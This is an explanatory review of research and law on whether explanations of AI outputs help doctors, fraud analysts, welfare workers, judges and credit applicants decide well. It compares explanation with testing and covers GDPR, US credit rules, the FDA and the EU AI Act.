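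The AI's accuracy can also determine who benefits. Xu and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases less accurately on dark skin than on light skin. The gap narrowed when the doctors used an AI that was right 84% of the time, but widened when they used one that was right 47% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the gap shrank from 3.3 to 1.7 points among lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 points among doctors, though both changes could be due to chance.

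Expertise matters because a person needs something to compare the explanation with. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border may look again and start to see one, while a dermatologist knows how irregular a harmless mole can be. A medical degree isn't always enough, since the text in Kayser and colleagues' study misled doctors who could read X-rays but didn't specialise in them. Knowledge of the particular task seems to be what counts, but even that has limits. When Solomon and colleagues gave doctors X-rays with confirmed diagnoses for comparison, the images made no difference to how they did on cases the AI got wrong.

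The trials also used different kinds of written explanation. GPT-4V wrote a justification for a diagnosis that another model had made. Kayser and colleagues used a smaller model, trained on sentences from real radiology reports, that wrote its text to fit a diagnosis it had already chosen. Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4 reason before it gave a diagnosis, so a mistake in the reasoning could have led to the wrong answer. A text written to fit a diagnosis will usually look consistent with it, which gives readers one less way to spot an error.

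This makes the quality of explanations harder to improve than it seems. If developers train a model to describe images more accurately, its explanations will become more convincing for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. Doctors would benefit more from explanations that get visibly worse, or express doubt, when the diagnosis is likely to be wrong. When another model writes the explanation on request and is told to mention only what it is certain of, the explanation instead sounds confident even when the diagnosis is likely to be wrong.

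### From vignettes to patients

None of these trials measured patient outcomes. A right answer in a vignette counts the same whether the disease is trivial or fatal, so the scores don't show how much harm the errors would have done. Half of the photos in the mole experiment showed melanomas, a far higher proportion than people would find among their own moles. Doctors who diagnosed a rash from a photo couldn't touch it, order a test or ask how long the patient had had it. In practice, that information might expose the AI's error, but a busy doctor might also spend less time on the case than a study volunteer.

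The participants also used the AI in a single session, so the trials don't show how doctors would treat its explanations after months of use.

The language models are also old. GPT-4V and the version of GPT-4 that Spitzer and colleagues used both date from early 2024 or before, and current models make fewer mistakes. If lay people reacted to an AI that was right 95% of the time as they did to the one in the mole experiment, written explanations would improve their accuracy by almost 12 points and the answer alone by about 7. On the 5% of photos the AI got wrong, they would still do 21 points worse than without it. The drop might be even larger, because a better model's mistakes are likely to be harder to see and its explanations for them better written.

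## Evaluations in credit, fraud, courts and welfare

A shop that blocks a payment or a bank that refuses a loan may tell the customer almost nothing, whereas doctors usually discuss a diagnosis with the patient. Staff who use an AI's output in such cases must decide whether to follow it. The people it describes need to find out whether the decision was based on a mistake, or what they could change to get a different one.

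### Fraud analysts at work

Online shops approve most card payments automatically, refuse a few, and leave the uncertain ones to human analysts. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help with this work. It used real payments from a large retailer whose model scores each one from 0 to 1,000. Analysts review most payments that score between 500 and 617. Three professional analysts took part and could approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

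The analysts reviewed 500 payments in each of seven conditions. In the first they saw only the payment details, in the second they also saw the model's score, and in the other five they saw an explanation as well. Three of the explanations came from the feature attribution methods LIME, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP, and each listed the six inputs that had contributed most to the score. The other two were placebos. One listed random inputs, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

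Accuracy is a poor measure of this work. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, so approving everything would have been right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead estimated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

lost revenue = (0.8 × value of genuine payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine payments)

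A genuine payment is worth four times its amount because the customer will probably come back and spend more. Declining it costs 0.8 times its amount, since many customers pay another way and few leave for good. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its amount, partly because it can attract more fraud. If fraudulent and genuine payments had the same average amount, approving everything would lose about 13%.

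| What the analysts saw | Lost revenue | Accuracy | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 seconds |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 seconds |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 seconds |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 seconds |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 seconds |

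The score saved 28 seconds per payment. About 22 seconds came from analysts passing fewer payments to a senior colleague, which the researchers counted as ten extra minutes each. SHAP and TreeInterpreter added about 15 seconds without clearly improving any decision. The analysts said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone, although LIME had the highest estimated loss. They recognised the placebo explanations as poor information but decided about as well with them as with the real ones.

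An earlier experiment with the same analysts seemed more favourable to explanations. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent, measured accuracy, and didn't let the analysts pass payments on. Accuracy fell from 62% with the details alone to 51% with the score, then rose to between 57% and 60% with explanations. Analysts who expect most payments to be genuine will miss many frauds in such a sample, so the figures are weak evidence about their normal work.

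Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations in the earlier experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not. The two experiments therefore disagree most clearly about the score, which lowered accuracy in the earlier experiment and raised it in the new one.

Both experiments had only three analysts. In the later one, the conditions came in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the time saved, especially with the placebos, which came last. The analysts got no feedback on their decisions, as they would at work, and such feedback might have taught them to use the explanations better. In interviews, they asked for explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data. One suggested putting all the important details in one window, which might help more than another list of scores.

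### A comparison with lower stakes

Written reasoning had mixed effects in an experiment on tutoring, where a mistake does much less harm. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Good praise is specific and recognises effort, unlike "good job". Participants saw GPT-4's verdict, which was right in 80% of the cases, either alone or with written reasoning, highlighted words or both.

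In cases the AI got wrong, people made a mistake 71% of the time when they saw only its verdict and 77% when they also saw written reasoning. In cases the AI got right, reasoning reduced mistakes from 17% to 14%. Reasoning therefore increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlighting had no clear effect on either. Overall accuracy rose slightly with reasoning, from 72% to 74%, though this could be chance. People without any AI also made mistakes in 53% of the cases the AI got wrong, so the AI caused only part of the measured overreliance.

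People took longer with explanations here too, spending 10 to 13 seconds on a case, compared with about 6 or 7 with the verdict alone. The trained tutors overruled the AI more often than the others, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and were slightly less accurate overall. Without AI, they had done no better than the others, so their training apparently didn't help them know when to overrule it.

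A tutoring company might accept a few more wrong verdicts to get more right ones. A welfare agency has a harder choice, because failing to identify a child in danger and investigating a harmless family do different kinds of damage to different people.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Officials can sometimes catch a model's mistakes without any explanation. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for families reported for possible child abuse or neglect. The workers decide which reports to investigate. If the model predicts a very high risk that a child will later have to leave home, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", but a worker can still reject it with a supervisor's approval.

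A software fault caused the model to treat some facts about families as zero, so workers sometimes saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. They examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

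Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled by mistake, so they noticed some false alarms but still followed most of them. They did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good. After visiting the families, social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

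The workers took the tool into account. The share of the highest-risk reports they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers could correct them because they had heard the call, could look up the family's records, and had learned to decide without a score. An explanation might have revealed that the model was using a zero where the records showed something else. It might also have looked like a complete summary and discouraged workers from opening the records. The study couldn't test either possibility, because nobody at the hotline had explanations.

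It also doesn't show that workers can recognise a bad forecast in general. The model had missed facts that were in the records, so workers could see what was wrong. An error is much harder to see when the model has the right facts but gives them too much or too little weight. The recalculated scores may also include some information the county learned only after the call, though the researchers think this had little effect.

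### Judges and defendants

Judges in some American courts see a score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Advocates expected these scores to greatly reduce the number of people in jail. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' review of earlier research, one study found no effect and another found a much smaller reduction than expected, largely because judges differed so much in how closely they followed the scores.

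Those differences can be unfair. A study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that the racial gap in detention grew after the introduction of risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where clerical errors led to wrong sentencing recommendations, judges were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences than those that were too harsh. These studies show that people may use their power to overrule a score unevenly, but none tested whether explanations would help.

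For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. A legal expert explained that a defence lawyer used to be able to question a probation officer who predicted that someone would reoffend. The lawyer can't cross-examine a model's score. A list of the score's inputs would help the lawyer find a wrong entry in the criminal record, but to challenge the prediction itself, the lawyer would also need to know how the model weighs the entries and how well it works for similar defendants.

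### What a refused applicant can work out

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a lender calculates

score = 100 − 5 × debt in thousands of dollars − 20 × missed payments in the past two years

and approves anyone who scores at least 50. Ana owes $8,000 and her file shows one missed payment, so her score is 100 − 40 − 20 = 40, and the lender refuses her. Two different changes would each reverse the decision. If she owed $6,000, her score would be 100 − 30 − 20 = 50. If she had no missed payment, it would be 100 − 40 = 60.

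The lender could give Ana two reasons, "too much debt" and "missed payment". She would know what counted against her, but not how much she needs to change or whether fixing one problem is enough. She might pay off $1,000, apply again with a score of 45 and get another refusal.

A counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan if you had owed $6,000" would give her a target of paying off $2,000. But she couldn't use it to work out what happens if something else changes. For example, if she misses another payment while she saves the money, her score will be 100 − 30 − 40 = 30.

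This counterfactual would also be bad advice if the missed payment were a mistake in her file. Ana would already be entitled to the loan, but might spend $2,000 to qualify for it. Telling her "You would have got the loan with no missed payments" would instead lead her to check the record. Both explanations are faithful to the model, so a lender that shows only one chooses for her whether to try to meet its standard or contest the decision.

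With the formula and her own data, Ana could work all this out herself. She could also see that one missed payment counts against her as much as $4,000 of debt, and argue that this is too harsh. But she can use the formula only because it has two inputs.

### The European right to an explanation

An Austrian case concerned the difference between having a formula and being able to use it. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The firm told her it had given some of her social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

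Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it is. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their personal data it used and how it reached the result. The main purpose is to help people exercise their GDPR rights to give their own view and challenge the decision.

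The judges rejected both disclosing only a complex formula, such as an algorithm, and describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and easy to understand. In Nyrup and Robinson's terms, disclosing the formula would remove secrecy as a barrier to understanding, but complexity and limited technical literacy would remain. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

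The judges suggested that a counterfactual, a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, could be enough. For Ana, the sentence about owing $6,000 might satisfy this part of the law without mentioning the missed payment. To find the mistake, she would also need to use her separate right under the GDPR to see her data and check that they are correct. And she might misread the counterfactual, as many participants did in Xuan and colleagues' experiment.

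The company's explanation must be faithful to what it actually did, but this requirement is hard for a customer to enforce. An expert appointed by a Vienna court recommended giving the woman the formula, the value assigned to each item of her data, and a year's worth of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't adopt that list. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice also ruled that Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally let trade secrets override the customer's right.

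The ruling may not help someone whose score was only one of several things an official considered. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases by giving people a right to an explanation of the decision's main elements and of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in it. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati, 2025) argues that legal rights of this kind are too vague to enforce because lawmakers haven't agreed on what a good explanation contains. The Austrian case makes the right clearer for credit scores, but courts still have to judge each explanation, and the ruling doesn't require companies to test whether customers understand the explanations they receive.

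### A formula that anyone can use

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, has gone further than the ruling requires. In March 2026 it introduced a new score that runs from 100 to 999 points and depends on twelve criteria. The old score used about 250 pieces of data, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA says people can calculate the new score from their own data without knowing statistics.

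Some people whose rating had fallen although their finances hadn't changed still complained, according to vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations. One person with a rating of only "good" said the drop was neither transparent nor justified. Publishing a formula lets people see how they got their new score, but not why the old model rated them higher or whether the new one is fairer. The complaints illustrate this limit, though they don't show how common such dissatisfaction is.

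### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American applicants for credit have a narrower right, but it applies whether or not a computer made the decision alone. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Telling applicants that their score was too low isn't enough. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances too high compared with the credit limit. They don't have to say how much lower the balances would need to be.

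Even choosing the main reason can be difficult. Compared with someone with no debt and no missed payments, Ana lost 40 points for her debt and 20 for her missed payment. Compared with a typical applicant, who owes $7,000 and has missed no payments, she lost only 5 points for her debt and 20 for her missed payment. Her lender could honestly put either reason first, depending on the comparison it used.

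The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, addressed AI in two guidance documents. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the first said that lenders who use complex algorithms still have to meet the notice requirements. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), dealt with whether such lenders could rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*; Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025).

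The requirement comes from the regulation, so the withdrawal didn't remove it. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out that the bureau didn't dispute the content of the documents it withdrew. The bureau has since revised Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026, but NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* doesn't list the notices among the three major changes.

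One of those changes could still make the notices less useful. The bureau now says the Act doesn't prohibit lending rules that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. An applicant might learn from a notice that such a rule led to the refusal but have no grounds under the Act to challenge it.

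## Costs of each approach and the case for testing instead of explaining

Explanations take time to produce and read, and in many experiments they haven't improved decisions. Some researchers in medicine therefore want hospitals to put the effort into testing AI systems instead.

### The argument for testing

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. Doctors have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for more than half a century without fully understanding how it works. They are right to do so, because trials have shown it helps. But medical theories have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because they thought it would make cancer less likely to return. Trials showed it was no better than less drastic surgery. On this view, an AI system that has passed rigorous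 tests doesn't need to explain its outputs, and a hospital that picks a less accurate model because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the subject and found no consensus or trend towards one. The figurehead for one side was London, and for the other it was Floridi, who wants explainability added to the basic principles of medical ethics, such as justice and respect for patients' autonomy.

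Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to the explanations themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. Users often can't tell whether an explanation of a single output makes sense, so they fall back on intuition, as Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the objection in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. The same methods can still be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, for example when the heat maps for hundreds of X-rays all highlight the hospital's watermark. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, want experts in each field to agree on procedures for checking a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify the systems that pass.

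### Testing the model or testing the people who use it

A model can do well on an accuracy test without helping anyone. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests by themselves. On recordings of past calls, the system recognised more, and sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who got the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers who didn't, because they rarely acted on the alerts properly.

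This result supports London, because it took a trial to discover that the alerts weren't helping. Advocates of explanations can also use it, because the trial couldn't show why dispatchers ignored the alerts. Amann and colleagues suspect that dispatchers didn't trust them, partly because there were many false alarms and partly because the system didn't show which part of the conversation had triggered an alert. An explanation might have helped dispatchers pick out the real emergencies, but it would also have given them more to read during a call, when every minute without chest compressions makes survival less likely. Another trial would be needed to find out which effect is larger.

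### What a test leaves open

Critics of London's argument say that drugs are a poor comparison. Doctors can often apply the results of a drug trial at other hospitals, but a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, give the example of a Google system that checks photos of patients' eyes for diabetic retinopathy. It was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit photos. In clinics, many photos were dark, blurred or off-centre, and the system often couldn't read them, which made extra work for the nurses.

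A test in those clinics would have revealed this problem, but explaining each output wouldn't have solved it. Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that a doctor who knows which patients a model was trained on can judge whether a new patient resembles them, without any explanation of the output.

A harder problem is that test results are averages. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients and it is right about 950 of them (95%). If 50 of the 1,000 have a rare condition, the model could be right about only 35 of those 50 (70%) and 915 of the other 950 (96%). The hospital could calculate the accuracy for the rare condition separately, but someone would have to think of it. Even then, with only 50 patients, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Explanations can suggest which groups to check. Cinà and colleagues add that explanations can help developers discard a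 medically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

Doctors also have to weigh the model's output against other evidence. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, a CT scan shows what looks like an infected mass, but the patient's blood tests show no sign of infection. The doctor can't resolve this conflict by knowing the model's average accuracy. If an explanation shows that the model treated a lab result as harmless when the doctor finds it worrying, the doctor has a reason to doubt the output. Cinà and colleagues think this works better for patient records, where each input has a clear meaning, than for images. The explanation must also accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

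Theunissen and Browning describe a woman whose cancer was gone after gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors urged her to have another round because an AI system predicted that this would make the cancer much less likely to return. They couldn't tell her how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. They treated the prediction as if it settled the matter, while she was trying to weigh a lower risk against more months of misery. This is one anecdote, but most of what she wanted to know would have come from testing rather than from an explanation of the output.

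The same is true of the information that Ankolekar (2026, *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*) thinks patients should get: what the system recommends, how confident it is and what this means in practice, its known weaknesses, and the alternatives. A heat map shows none of these. Ploug and Holm (2025, *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*) likewise argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

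Cinà and colleagues conclude that developers should always test a medical system thoroughly, and that whether it also needs explanations depends on what it is for. Software that speeds up the reconstruction of a scan may not need any, while a model that predicts complications may need them if doctors are supposed to evaluate its reasons. This is sensible, though London could accept much of it. The remaining disagreement is about how much accuracy or money an explanation is worth.

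### Explaining the people behind the model

Theunissen and Browning propose an "institutional explanation", which gives doctors reasons to rely on a system in their own work. It covers what the developers wanted the system to do, how clinicians helped design it, how it performed in real clinics, which patients it may not work for, and when someone will check it again. For example, a doctor using software to detect skin cancer would learn that its training photos showed mostly light skin, so it is probably less reliable on dark skin.

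They compare this with surgery. Patients trust a surgeon because of the surgeon's years of training, official certification and oversight by colleagues, and a consent form works only because that trust already exists. In the same way, an accuracy score means little to a doctor who doesn't know who measured it or on which patients.

An institutional explanation also needs an expiry date. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict which patients would quickly get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, because the alternatives were about as uncertain. Eight months later, continuing to use it without an independent test was much harder to justify, because the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, and doctors knew much more.

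Their account of the pneumonia model is less convincing. They argue that feature scores would only have confirmed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, whereas doctors needed to know that the predictions assumed patients would get the usual treatment for their condition. But the researchers discovered the problem by reading the asthma rule, and an institutional explanation can include such a discovery only after someone has made it.

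The developers also usually write the explanation, and they may leave out unflattering test results. Amann and colleagues warn that vendors can use technical explanations to make an unfair system look fair, and a polished account of a company's safeguards could do the same. Theunissen and Browning support their proposal with arguments and cases, not experiments. The human-AI card in Mozannar and colleagues' study was a simple version of that proposal, but the experiment didn't test whether the card itself helped.

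### Hundreds of experiments combined

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers converted each result to a common scale:

g = (team's average score − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

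They also applied a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how tasks are divided between people and AI.

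The result of combining people with an AI depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, people will find it harder to add anything as AI systems improve.

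*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. As before, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, people gained more from the AI in studies where it gave explanations. But the comparison is with people who had no AI, so the gain includes the benefit of the AI's answers. Studies with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. The AI agents could have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

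Isolating the effect of explanations requires comparing people who got an AI's answer and an explanation with people who got only the answer. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made this comparison using studies from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 10. The improvement was 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk of bias. In those with a low risk, it was 0.05, which could be chance. The effect didn't differ significantly between explanations that used feature scores, similar cases or counterfactuals.

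Explanations may work better if people later find out whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both, they did better (g = 0.30), though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. No experiment compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may account for the result. Feedback could plausibly help because it lets people learn which explanations tend to come with wrong answers. But a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis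 was right, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

### Time, secrecy and gaming

**Time and staff.** Each explanation takes time to read. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations by a language model made people slower and more likely to follow the AI, but no more accurate on average. The fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment took about 15 seconds longer per payment with SHAP, which adds up to more than four hours per 1,000 payments. A point score can be quick to use, but developers and doctors have to spend time choosing its items. Training takes the most time at the start. A 20-hour course for 200 doctors takes up 4,000 working hours, about two years for one full-time employee. Designs that make users think before they accept an answer add time to every case. A team of nurses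 who interpret alerts needs salaries for as long as the system runs. Testing a system in clinical trials is also often slow and expensive.

**Secrecy.** A company that publishes a simple formula lets others copy its product. Post hoc explanations reveal less, but Cinà and colleagues note that someone might still use them to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In medicine, this could reveal that the person had been treated for a certain disease. Companies can teach users about a model's weaknesses without disclosing how it works, though few will be eager to publicize them.

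**Gaming.** People can use what they learn about a score to raise it without changing what it is meant to measure. Ana, the refused loan applicant, could pay off the required $2,000 by borrowing it from her brother for a week. If the lender doesn't know, she gets the loan, although she still owes as much as before. The published formula and the counterfactual explanation both make this possible. But if she pays off the $2,000 from her savings, she is a safer borrower, so lenders shouldn't treat every response to an explanation as cheating. Gaming is a bigger problem in fraud detection, where a criminal who learns why a payment was blocked could work out how to get the next one through. Shops can limit this by showing explanations only to their analysts. Training staff gives the people being scored little to exploit, and patients seldom have a reason to trick a diagnostic model.

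### Upkeep and who pays for mistakes

When a developer updates a model, software can calculate new feature scores immediately. A hospital that uses a point score has to replace it wherever staff have written it down or memorised it, and lessons about the old model's weak spots may become harmful. A trial of one version is also only indirect evidence about the next, and companies often release new versions faster than hospitals can run trials. This is a serious problem for replacing explanation with testing. Hospitals could keep using a tested version, but they would miss later improvements.

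The approaches also place the burden of understanding on different people. Post hoc explanations place most of it on the reader. A doctor who misreads a heat map may get the blame for a wrong diagnosis, even if someone else chose the software and nobody taught the doctor to read heat maps. Simple models shift more of the work to developers, who have to make the model readable before anyone uses it. Training puts the burden on staff, who may have to fit the course into a full week. Testing puts it on companies and hospitals, but patients with rare conditions still suffer from errors that the tests were too small to detect.

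Patients and applicants usually have the least say in which approach an organisation chooses and the most to lose when it fails. They may also find an explanation hard to use. Ankolekar cites surveys in which 22% to 58% of EU citizens reported difficulty finding, understanding or using health information.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some programs that advise clinicians. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on it. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA asked developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. Much of this is closer to an institutional explanation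 than to a list of feature scores. The FDA also said that clinicians can't be expected to review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is urgent, as it is for the dispatchers in Copenhagen.

American law therefore lets a clinician's ability to check a recommendation replace some official scrutiny. This calls for caution, because in trials, doctors who could read an AI's reasons still accepted many of its mistakes.

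The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with obligations due to take effect in stages until 2027. Ankolekar expects many medical AI systems to fall into its high-risk category. As adopted, the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them and to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the outputs, including how accurate the system is and when it may fail. Developers must also design the system so that people can oversee it, overrule it and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The organisations must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A separate rule requires companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and softening the duty to educate staff.

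The Act thus requires information, oversight and training, but not simple models or a particular kind of explanation. Ankolekar shares Noë and colleagues' concern about the right to an explanation, because neither the Act nor the GDPR specifies what a meaningful explanation of a medical recommendation must contain. A hospital could comply by giving patients a page they can't understand. Ankolekar would judge an explanation by whether patients can say, after the appointment, what the system recommended, how certain the recommendation was and what else they could do.
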